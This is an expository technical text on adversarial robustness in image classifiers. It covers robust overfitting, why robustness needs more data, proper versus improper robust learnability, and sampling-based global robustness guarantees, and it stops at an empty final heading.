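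PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is stable at the training images. Even a perfect search would cover only the neighbourhoods of those images, because the training loss is a sum over them alone. Stability at new images depends on how the network generalises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that classical learning theory is of limited help here, because its guarantees apply to the total objective and not to the separate robustness requirements within it.

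### Perfect on the training set, useless elsewhere

For example, suppose inputs are numbers drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1, and the correct label is "low" below 0.5 and "high" otherwise. The training set has ten points: 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on to 0.95. A classifier gives the right label within 0.01 of each training point and the wrong label everywhere else. It is correct and stable at every training point for a budget of 0.01, so its robust accuracy on the training set is 100%.

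On new inputs its accuracy is 20%, because the ten intervals where it is right are each 0.02 long. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01 is zero. For instance, the input 0.153 gets the right label, but 0.162, which is 0.009 away, gets the wrong one. Every input in these intervals except the exact centres has a wrongly labelled input within 0.01, and a uniform draw has zero probability of landing on a centre.

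The positions of the points hardly matter. Accuracy is at most 20% for any ten points more than 0.02 apart, and robust accuracy stays at zero if every point is more than 0.01 from 0, 1 and the boundary at 0.5.

A cut-off at 0.5 also has 100% robust accuracy on the training set, and 98% on the population. If we score classifiers by their worst-case errors around the training points, roughly as adversarial training does, the cut-off and the bad classifier tie for first place. Something other than the objective has to favour the cut-off, such as the range of functions the network can represent, its starting weights or the path the weights take during training.

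Fifty evenly spaced points would be enough to cover the whole range on a line, but images have far too many dimensions for that. A perturbation budget of 8/255 allows a cube with sides of 16/255 in 3,072 dimensions around each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Together, these cubes fill less than one part in $10^{3600}$ of the space of possible images. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the figure is not an estimate of how many real photographs lie in a cube. But a photograph within 8 levels of another at all 3,072 values would be close to a duplicate, so stability on new photographs has to come from generalisation rather than coverage.

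### The gap on real images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, treated adversarial examples as a failure to generalise. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified almost all training images correctly even under attack. On the test set it classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. On MNIST the same method reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images.

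*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* gives figures for four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. All the networks were adversarially trained, and the attack was ten-step PGD. The training figures below are the test figures plus the reported gaps.

| Dataset | Budget ($L_\infty$) | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap in points |
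|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 90.5% | 82.3% | 8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 79.9% | 54.2% | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.5% | 43.5% | 50 |

The budgets differ, so the table does not rank the datasets by difficulty. Restricted ImageNet has the smallest budget by far, about a sixth of CIFAR-10's. The robust accuracies come from an attack, so they are upper bounds.

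The CIFAR-10 network's gap is much smaller on unaltered images than under attack. It correctly labels 99.8% of unaltered training images and 83.5% of unaltered test images. An ordinarily trained network in the same experiments had a gap of 6 points on unaltered images. Its gap under attack was zero because it failed on every training and test image, so a small gap is desirable only if robust accuracy is high.

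### Why robustness can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small, and they built a simple model in which a shortage of data provably causes this failure. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to a fixed pattern $\theta$ plus random noise if the label is $+1$, and to $-\theta$ plus noise if the label is $-1$. The entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, while the noise in each entry has a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A single entry therefore carries very little information about the label, but all $d$ together carry a lot. With a suitable constant for the noise, a classifier that compares new inputs with just one labelled example has an error of at most 1%.

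An adversary who may shift every entry by $\varepsilon$ can ruin this classifier. A template made from one example is mostly noise, with entries of size $d^{1/4}$ where those of the true pattern have size 1. By pushing each entry of a new input against the template, the adversary can change the total score by about $\varepsilon\cdot d\cdot d^{1/4}$, whereas the true pattern contributes only about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the template by $\sqrt n$. The adversary's push then becomes smaller than the contribution of the pattern once

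$$n\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy however large $d$ is, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows with $\sqrt d$.

Other learning algorithms cannot do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, about the same as always giving the same label. For the proof, they draw $\theta$ at random. Given the $n$ examples, new positive inputs follow a bell curve centred on some list of numbers $\bar z$, and new negative inputs follow the same curve centred on $-\bar z$. When $n$ is small, every entry of $\bar z$ is probably smaller than $\varepsilon$. The adversary can then subtract $\bar z$ from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones, so that both have the same distribution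 and no classifier can tell them apart.

The result depends heavily on the type of data. In a variant of the model, every entry is either $+1$ or $-1$, like a pixel in a black-and-white picture. One example is again enough for good ordinary accuracy. It is also enough for robustness, because a classifier can round each entry of a perturbed input to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

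Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks always needed more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These experiments fit the theory, but photographs don't follow bell curves, so the lower bound doesn't establish how many of them a network would need.

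### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training can also make a network less robust on new images as it continues. Their CIFAR-10 network reached its best robust accuracy on the test set, 56.8%, shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule cuts the size of the weight updates to a tenth. Over the remaining epochs its robust accuracy kept improving on the training images but fell to 48.6% on the test images. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

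| Dataset | Budget ($L_\infty$) | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The final ImageNet figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 9 points over the last epochs, but the drop is much larger than that.

Developers would not notice robust overfitting from the two figures they normally watch. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, and on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered test images also rose, from 86.1% to 86.6%, while robust test accuracy fell by 8 points. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from "catastrophic overfitting", where a network learns to resist only the weak attack used in its training. Developers can detect catastrophic overfitting by running a stronger attack on the training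 images, but detecting robust overfitting requires images outside the training set.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the version of the network that scored highest. For a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% they got by choosing the version with the test set itself. Common remedies for ordinary overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Covering random patches of the training images gave 51.2%, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and penalising large weights gave 44.8%.

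Early stopping also affected comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a method that adds a penalty when perturbations change the network's scores, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a clear advance on plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues showed that this figure came from a network saved before training finished, and that the error rose to 50.6% with full training. Plain adversarial training had an error of 43.2% when it was also stopped early.

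Larger networks were more robust on the test set, both at their best and at the end of training, but robustness still dropped between those two points at every size. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 additional images labeled by an ordinary classifier, the ResNet-18 reached 59.8% robust accuracy at its best. But its robust accuracy varied widely between epochs and averaged 52.9% at the end, so it still needed early stopping.

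*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains that images without reliable labels can help because stability does not depend on the correct label, so developers can improve it with any images from the right population. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in simple models like those of Schmidt's group, additional data can widen the gap between the errors of robust and ordinary classifiers on unaltered inputs before narrowing it.

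A smaller gap in robust accuracy between training and test images can also be misleading. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this gap to measure generalisation and counts a smaller one as better. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the gap on SVHN from 26 points to 6. But robust accuracy on the test images rose only from 54.2% to 57.9%. The rest of the narrowing came from a fall on the training images, from 79.9% to 64.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout narrowed the gap by 6 points while robust test accuracy stayed at about 43%.

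### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Plain adversarial training on a fixed set of photographs still overfits. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found the same pattern as Rice and colleagues in CIFAR-10 networks trained at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, mild at the smallest budget and more severe at the larger ones. *PRBench* (2025) lists overfitting as a significant weakness of the method, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls robust generalisation a persistent challenge. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including wrong labels in the training data, but have not agreed on one. For the simpler case of convex losses, *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives an upper limit on the generalisation gap, and this limit grows with the budget and the number of training steps. This matches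 what happens in networks, although their losses are not convex.

Overfitting also affects networks with certificates. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes networks, some with a billion or more weights, whose design limits how steeply their scores can change, so that every prediction comes with a certified radius. As the networks grew, their accuracy on unaltered images kept improving but their certified accuracy fell. The paper attributes the decline to the small size of the datasets and adds synthetic images to counter it. Since certified accuracy does not depend on any attack, a weak search for perturbations cannot explain the decline.

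A standard remedy is now to add synthetic images from diffusion models, which learn from real pictures to generate new ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tested from zero to 50 million synthetic images on CIFAR-10 and concluded that adding more is still important.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) can be compared fairly directly with the 2020 work of Rice and colleagues, because both used a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. After 2,400 epochs, the newer network had a robust accuracy of 73.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.8% in 2020 under the weaker PGD attack. Longer training improved the newer network, whereas in 2020 it was harmful after about the first hundred epochs. Synthetic data probably explains much of the difference but not all of it, since the new method also adds noise to the images and filters them before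 classification. The newer network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attack.

Many public models do considerably worse. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones and found robust accuracies of 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 and 16% to 54% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, and 26% to 64% on ImageNet at 4/255. In direct comparisons between CIFAR-10 models of the same architecture, the robust model was 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images.

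Scale alone may not make classifiers as robust as people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how robust accuracy grows with computing power, model size and synthetic data. The trends it found suggest that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The estimate assumes 2024 training methods, and better ones would lower it. In a small study reported in the same paper, people labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the perturbation had changed the others so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that study is right, 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the wrong target, because some perturbations within the usual budget change the correct answer.

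A related gap appears in vision-language models, which match images to written class names and can handle classes absent from their training. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) tuned the text prompts of such a model for robustness, using only some of the classes in each of 11 datasets. At an attack budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 27.5% on new images of those classes and 15.7% on the classes left out of the tuning. Most of this difference comes from a general drop in accuracy, which also fell on unaltered images, from 60.0% to 39.0%. Of the images that the model labelled correctly without an attack, it still labelled 46% correctly under attack in the tuned classes and 40% in the others.

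### A robust classifier can exist without anyone finding it

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues from the distances between classes that classifiers could improve on these low robust accuracies on the standard image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the smallest $L_\infty$ distance between two training images of different classes was 0.212, about seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. No test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. SVHN had a minimum of 0.094 after three bad examples were removed, including an image that appeared twice with different labels.

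Suppose the same is true of the population, and that any two possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. A classifier could measure the distance from its input to the nearest possible image of each class and choose the class with the smallest distance. For a real image of a cat, the distance to the nearest cat image is 0 and the distance to every other class is at least $2r$. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each of these distances by less than $r$. The nearest cat image is then less than $r$ away and every other class is more than $r$ away, so the classifier still answers "cat". This classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% at every budget below $r$.

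The argument rules out a general conflict between accuracy and robustness as an explanation of the gap. Tsipras and colleagues had described a population in which any highly accurate classifier must be fragile, which suggested that the conflict might exist everywhere. But the classes in that population overlap, and the conflict arises only when the perturbation budget is at least as large as the distance between the class averages, conditions that benchmark images do not meet.

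The proof does not supply a usable classifier, because its classifier needs every possible image of every class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the proof does not guarantee that a new image of a cat is closer to a training image of a cat than to one of a dog. The proof also assumes that the classes are separated across the whole population. The paper measured this separation on samples and acknowledges that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in them.

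Neural networks can have this problem despite their flexibility. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that if the classes are well separated and the budget is suitable, infinitely many large networks have almost no error in adversarial training and a low robust error on new data. But good and bad solutions can fit the training points equally well, as with the cut-off at 0.5 in the example on the line, and the proof does not show that training will find a good one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning classifiers that generalise robustly, and stresses the amount of training data.

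### Classes that no ordinary rule can learn robustly

Choosing the classifier that does best on the perturbed training data can fail no matter how much data there is. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) studies learning rules that start with a fixed class of classifiers, such as all those with straight-line boundaries. A "proper" rule must return a member of the class, while an "improper" rule may return something else, such as a vote among several members.

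The relevant measure of a class's size is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every combination of two labels. The cut-offs on a line have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give a single input either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two inputs "high" and the larger one "low". For ordinary accuracy, a proper rule can learn any class with a finite VC dimension by choosing the member with the fewest training errors. With enough data, that member's error comes as close as desired to the lowest in the class, whatever the population.

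Montasser and colleagues prove that this fails for robust accuracy, even with a VC dimension of 1 and a perfectly robust classifier in the class. The idea of the proof can be illustrated with 100 training examples and 300 inputs that are far apart, all with the correct label $+1$. Every classifier in the class labels all 300 correctly, but it has a flaw (a nearby input that it labels $-1$) next to each of exactly 100 of them. The class has one classifier for each possible choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

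The population consists of 200 of the 300 inputs, all equally likely. One classifier has its flaws only near the 100 inputs outside the population, so its robust accuracy is perfect, but the learner does not know which inputs those are. The training set contains at most 100 different inputs, and the learner can easily find a classifier that is stable at all of them. The 100 flaws of that classifier must then lie near inputs missing from the training set. At least half of the missing inputs belong to the population, so on average over the possible populations, at least 50 of the population's 200 inputs are unstable, which is a robust error of at least 25%. More data would help with this class, so Montasser and colleagues combine similar families for every sample size into one class whose VC dimension is still at most 1. For any number of examples, a proper rule then fails on some population.

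In the example, a majority vote of any three classifiers is right at every nearby input, because no two classifiers share a flaw and so at most one of the three can be wrong at a given input. The majority classifier has no flaws, so it does not belong to the class.

Montasser and colleagues show that a more elaborate vote works for every class with a finite VC dimension. Their rule trains many classifiers, each on a small part of the data, and combines them so that the majority is right at every permitted perturbation of every training example. This alone would not be enough, as the example on the line shows. What makes the result carry over to the population is that a few training examples determine the whole vote. If $k$ of the $m$ examples determine a classifier that is correct and stable at all $m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its robust error on the population is at most

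$$\frac{k\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

With $k=100$, $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 9.4%. Defining the bad classifier on the line requires all ten of its training points, so the formula gives no guarantee for it.

The theorem assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same population as future inputs, and that the learner knows which perturbations the adversary may use. It covers two labels, with an extension to more, and requires the learner to succeed on every possible population. The number of examples required can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, though Montasser and colleagues do not know whether that many are necessary. They also ignore computing time and acknowledge that their rule may be impractical.

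The theorem identifies a problem that could occur in neural networks, but it does not explain the gap on CIFAR-10. The class in the proof is artificial, and the paper leaves open whether any particular network architecture behaves this way. Photographs are also just one population, and not the worst possible one, so the theorem does not show that adversarial training must fail on them. The distinction between proper and improper rules is also less strict for networks than it sounds, because a larger network can compute the vote of several smaller ones.

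## What a sample of stable points says about unseen inputs

Adversarial training makes a network stable at its training images in particular, so stability at those images is poor evidence of stability at new ones. Held-out inputs, which were not used in training, are much better evidence. A sample of them can show that unstable inputs are rare, but it cannot show that a useful classifier is stable at every possible input, because every useful classifier is unstable at some inputs.

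### Why no useful classifier is stable everywhere

A classifier that is stable at every possible input for a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ must be constant, because any image can be changed into any other in steps of size at most $\varepsilon$, and no step changes the label. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, this takes at most 32 steps.

The input space only has to be connected, or in one piece, and need not contain straight lines. For any input $a$, let $A$ be the set of all inputs with the same label as $a$. Stability means that every input within $\varepsilon$ of a member of $A$ is also in $A$. If some inputs were outside $A$, there would be a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ between them and $A$. A connected space has no such gaps, so $A$ is the whole space.

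Stored images have whole-number pixel values, which leaves small gaps between them, but the walk still works if the budget is at least one level, and it then takes at most 255 steps. The argument fails only if the gaps are wider than the budget. Real photographs of different classes may well have gaps that wide between them, as the distances measured on CIFAR-10 suggest, so a classifier could in principle be stable at every real photograph. The theorem covers all possible inputs, including meaningless blends of a cat and a truck.

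In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that tests on sampled points are inconclusive, and that whenever the verification competition VNN-COMP reports a network as robust, the report must be wrong. In their example, a standard program learns to separate the numbers 0, 0.3 and 0.4 from 0.7 and 1, and puts the cut-off at about 0.6946. All five training points are stable at any budget below 0.0054, but the input at the cut-off is not stable at any budget.

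A verifier's proof at one test image is correct for that image, even if the classifier is unstable at other inputs. The theorem also gives no information about how common unstable inputs are. If the inputs in this example are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.005, the unstable ones lie between 0.6896 and 0.6996, so the classifier is stable at 99% of inputs.

In a 2025 version of the paper, Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for unstable inputs directly. They ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on two copies of the same network to find two inputs that are within the budget of each other but receive different labels. Even at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001, Marabou found such a pair in under two seconds for a small MNIST network and in under a minute for a traffic-sign network. It timed out after an hour on two convolutional networks, although the theorem guarantees that a pair exists.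 The search did not require the inputs to look like digits or traffic signs.

### Abstention and confidence thresholds

A useful classifier can have a weaker form of global robustness if it is allowed to decline to answer. Leino and colleagues took this approach in 2021, using the extra "abstain" output described earlier. Two inputs within the budget of each other must not receive different class labels, but either may receive "abstain".

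Suppose a classifier answers "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it, and an adversary can move any input by up to 0.01. The modified version abstains wherever the original is unstable, between 0.49 and 0.51. The adversary can make it abstain by moving 0.485 to 0.495, but cannot turn a "low" into a "high". If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the modified version abstains on 2% of them. This is an improvement only if something else, such as a person or a backup system, can handle those inputs.

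The other approach keeps the ordinary labels but requires stability only where the classifier is confident. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, credit this version to work by Athavale and colleagues in 2024, among others. For a confidence threshold $\kappa$ and a required radius $r$, it demands that

$$\mathrm{conf}(x)\ge\kappa\ \Longrightarrow\ \rho(f,x)\ge r\qquad\text{for every possible input }x .$$

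Here $\mathrm{conf}(x)$ is the largest softmax output, where softmax converts the scores to positive numbers that add up to 1. A walk from one class to another no longer leads to a contradiction, because confidence drops near the boundary, where the top two scores are equal. However, a classifier whose confidence never reaches the threshold satisfies the condition trivially.

If a network has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, every input whose top score leads the next by more than $\sqrt2\,Lr$ is stable for a Euclidean budget of $r$. This threshold follows from the certificate formula for single inputs, and it applies to unseen inputs as well. With $L=1$ and $r=0.5$, a lead of 0.71 is enough.

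The threshold is hard to compute for most networks because they have no useful Lipschitz constant. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence by how far the top score exceeds the second highest, and look for the smallest margin above which a given perturbation never changes the label. Their program, VHAGaR, treats this as an optimisation problem over all possible images. Finding a confident input whose label changes raises the lower bound on the margin, and proving that no such input exists above some margin lowers the upper bound.

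One test blacked out a square of three by three pixels at the centre of an MNIST image, to find how confident the network had to be in a "2" before this could never change its answer to "3". VHAGaR found the exact threshold within three hours. Two simpler methods, which examined only sampled images, gave values about a third as high. Across all the experiments, the lower limits from dataset images were on average 9.2 times lower than VHAGaR's. Sampling can therefore miss inputs that the network classifies confidently but that still fail when perturbed. However, some of the missed failures may never occur in use, because Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen count meaningless noise as a possible input, as nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones.

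Exact verification also works only on small networks. Blohm and colleagues put the limit for existing methods at a few hundred parameters (weights and similar numbers), whereas a typical image classifier has millions.

### What 3,000 clean checks prove

Sampling works for large networks if the claim is about most inputs, not all. For a fixed classifier and budget, we call an input a failure if the classifier labels it wrongly or a verifier cannot prove it stable. Let $p$ be the unknown share of failures in the population. If we draw $n$ inputs independently from the population, the probability that none fails is $(1-p)^n$.

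Suppose 3,000 inputs all pass. If $p$ were 0.001 or more, the probability of such a clean result would be at most

$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.0497 .$$

So we can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 input in 1,000 fails. The 95% means that if the true share of failures is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the procedure wrongly supports this claim in fewer than 5% of samples. In general, if $n$ checks find no failures, we can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that the true share of failures $p$ is below $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, which is about $3/n$ at 95%.

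A failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean about 10,000 failures in ten million uses. We would need about 30 million checks with no failures to lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses.

The bound does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. The sample is used to estimate how often inputs from the population fail, much as a poll can estimate a vote without reaching most voters. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen object to point-by-point checks because a finite set of neighbourhoods cannot cover a space with so many dimensions, and because stability in some neighbourhoods does not imply stability in others. Both statements are true, but the estimate does not require the sample to cover the space.

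The calculation holds only if the sampled inputs come from the same population as the inputs the classifier will receive in use, and if the classifier is final before anyone draws the sample. If developers try many networks on one sample and keep the one that passes, the clean result is partly luck. The bound also applies only to a randomly drawn future input, whereas an adversary who can choose which input to attack will look for one of the failures, however rare.

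An image classifier under attack usually fails on some inputs in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error. With confidence $1-\delta$, the share of the population that passes is at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ below the share of the sample that passes. For 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, this is 1.2 percentage points. A certified accuracy of 60% on the CIFAR-10 test set therefore supports a claim of at least 58.8% on the population, provided that nobody used the test set to choose the network.

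### One sample for every confidence level

The simple bound applies to a budget fixed in advance. Developers might prefer to look at the results first and then claim the largest radius the sample supports, perhaps with a larger radius for more confident predictions. The claim then depends on the sample, so the calculation above no longer holds. Blohm and colleagues solve this problem by proving a guarantee for all radii and almost all confidence levels at once.

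Their method needs a local checker, a program that estimates the stability radius at a given input. Write $\hat\rho(x)$ for its estimate. The method maps each sampled input to a pair of numbers,

$$q(x)=\big(\hat\rho(x),\ \mathrm{conf}(x)\big),$$

and ignores everything else about it. An image with thousands of pixel values becomes a single point on a plane. A counterexample to the claim "confidence of at least $\kappa$ implies a radius of at least $r$" is a point in the region

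$$R(r,\kappa)=\{\text{radius below } r \text{ and confidence at least }\kappa\},$$

which is a corner of the plane. Each choice of $r$ and $\kappa$ gives a different corner.

The sample has to be an epsilon-net for these corners, meaning that it contains at least one point in every corner with probability at least $\eta$. (The "epsilon" here is this probability, not a perturbation budget.) Any corner that contains no sample points must therefore have probability below $\eta$.

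Blohm and colleagues adapt a textbook proof that a large enough random sample is almost certainly an epsilon-net. Suppose a sample of $s$ points misses some corner of probability at least $\eta$. A second sample of the same size is expected to have at least $\eta s$ points in that corner, and has at least $\eta s/2$ there with probability at least $1-e^{-\eta s/8}$. Suppose the two samples are then pooled and the $2s$ points are split at random into two halves. If a corner contains at least $\eta s/2$ of the pooled points, the probability that they all land in the second half is at most $2^{-\eta s/2}$.

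There are infinitely many corners, but together they can pick out at most $(2s)^2$ different subsets of the pooled points, because each corner depends on only two numbers. Adding up the probabilities gives

$$\Pr[\text{the sample is not an epsilon-net}]\ \le\ \frac{(2s)^2\,2^{-\eta s/2}}{1-e^{-\eta s/8}} .$$

The numerator has one factor that grows with the square of $s$ and another that shrinks exponentially, so a large enough sample makes the bound as small as we like. The exponent 2 is the VC dimension of the corners, which doesn't depend on the network, the number of classes or the image size.

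A corner might also be improbable simply because few inputs are so confident. In that case most of the confident inputs could still be unstable. The method therefore uses the same sample to find a maximum threshold $\kappa_{\max}$ that at least a share $p_{\min}$ of the population reaches. The full guarantee is as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, for every radius $r$ and every threshold $\kappa\le\kappa_{\max}$, if no sampled input falls in $R(r,\kappa)$, then

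$$\Pr\big[\hat\rho(X)<r\ \big|\ \mathrm{conf}(X)\ge\kappa\big]\ <\ \frac{\eta}{p_{\min}},$$

where $X$ is a new input from the population. The division by $p_{\min}$ turns a small share of all inputs into a possibly larger share of the confident ones.

Blohm and colleagues used two kinds of checker. One was the PGD attack, and the other was auto_LiRPA, an incomplete verifier that computes limits on a network's scores throughout a neighbourhood. The verifier is slower, so they accepted a weaker guarantee for it:

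| Checker | $\eta$ | $p_{\min}$ | $\delta$ | Sample size | Limit on failures among confident inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 989,534 | 1% |
| auto_LiRPA | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 31,635 | 5% |

Most of the checks are needed to cover every radius and threshold at once. For a single pair chosen in advance, the simple bound would reach the same $\eta$ of 0.0001 with about 53,000 clean checks, with the same error probability for this part of the argument (0.005, half of $\delta$). Even after 989,534 checks, a corner that is empty in the sample may contain up to 1,000 of every ten million inputs.

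The sample also gives a radius for each new input, based on its confidence. For a confidence $\kappa$, the method returns

$$M(\kappa)=\text{the smallest } \hat\rho(x) \text{ among sampled inputs with } \mathrm{conf}(x)\ge\kappa .$$

Suppose the sampled inputs with confidences 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 have radii 0.03, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.05. A new input with confidence 0.85 gets a radius of 0.05, the smaller of the two radii at higher confidences. This radius is a prediction, not a certificate, and the probability that it is too high is below $\eta$ times the number of steps in $M$. With $\eta=0.0001$ and 60 steps, the largest number in the experiments, that limit is 0.6%. A single confident but fragile input in the sample reduces $M$ at every lower confidence level, so the guaranteed radius may be valid but too small to be useful.

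### How the guarantee held up on new images

Blohm and colleagues tested their method on 40 networks, which had four architectures and either ordinary training or the adversarial training method TRADES. After computing $M$ from one set of images, they checked whether the 10,000 images of the standard test set respected it. They repeated this in 230 trials, and in 211 of them the test images were consistent with the guarantee:

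| Architecture | Dataset | Parameters | Checker | Consistent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeedForward | MNIST | 39,000 | auto_LiRPA | 50 of 50 |
| FeedForward | MNIST | 39,000 | PGD attack | 44 of 50 |
| ConvBig | MNIST | 1.7 million | auto_LiRPA | 28 of 30 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.3 million | PGD attack | 42 of 50 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 9.5 million | PGD attack | 47 of 50 |

The remaining 19 trials are 8.3% of the total, whereas $\delta$ allows the guarantee to fail in 1%. The comparison is inexact because the test set is a sample. At the highest threshold, perhaps 130 of the 10,000 test images are confident enough to count, so two failures among them exceed the 1% limit. The worst rates the researchers measured in trials with PGD were 1.65% and 1.70%, so these violations were small.

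For the verifier, the paper allows fewer than 10 failures on the test set per step of $M$, but its stated $\eta$ of 0.0025 implies a limit of 25. The two inconsistent ConvBig trials appear to break only the stricter limit, so they may not be real violations.

Blohm and colleagues offer another explanation. Five of the six violations for FeedForward came from the same split of the data, and they saw a similar pattern for ResNet20. Without those two groups of trials, they count five violations in 180, or 2.8%. They chose which groups to leave out after seeing the results, so this figure supports their explanation better than it supports the reliability of the method.

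### Noisy copies, attacks and a shifted sample

The sample is a problem because its 989,534 images are not independent draws from the population. Blohm and colleagues did not have that many fresh photographs, so they held out a fifth of the training images and filled out the sample by adding random noise to copies of them. On CIFAR-10, the sample has about 99 noisy copies of each of 10,000 photographs.

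Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows an unusual scene on which the network is fragile. The probability that a set of 10,000 photographs contains no such scene is $(1-0.0001)^{10000}$, or 37%, and making noisy copies of those photographs won't add one. With 10,000 independent images, the sample-size formula supports an $\eta$ of about 0.0072 instead of 0.0001. For $p_{\min}=0.01$, this raises the limit on failures among confident inputs from 1% to 72%. The test results suggest that the method works much better than this in practice, but the stated guarantee applies only to noisy versions of the held-out photographs.

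The paper has a theorem for samples from the wrong distribution. Let $\Lambda$ be the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The guarantee then becomes

$$\Pr\big[\hat\rho(X)<r\ \big|\ \mathrm{conf}(X)\ge\kappa\big]\ <\ \frac{\eta+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}.$$

With the PGD parameters, a distance of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%, and a distance of 0.005 raises it above 100%, where it is useless. Total variation is also a harsh measure for noisy images. Original photographs have whole-number pixel values, and noisy copies generally do not unless someone rounds them. The event "all pixel values are whole numbers" would then have probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other, so $\Lambda$ would be 1. (The Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how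 far images move, would count slight noise as a small shift.)

The proof only uses probabilities of corners in the plane of radius and confidence, so we can measure $\Lambda$ on that plane instead. It could be small there even if noise changes every pixel, because the noise may hardly change how often an image falls in a given corner. But estimating $\Lambda$ there requires a large sample of real images, which we could use for the guarantee directly.

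The guarantee's scope depends on the checker. auto_LiRPA gives lower bounds on the radius, so its guarantee also holds for the true radius. PGD gives only upper bounds, so its guarantee limits how often PGD will change a label within distance $r$ on new inputs, but a stronger attack might succeed at smaller distances on many more of them. The test-set trials cannot detect this problem because they used the same checker. All of the CIFAR-10 results relied on PGD, so among these experiments only the MNIST results with auto_LiRPA concern true stability.

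### Why random noise rarely finds adversarial inputs

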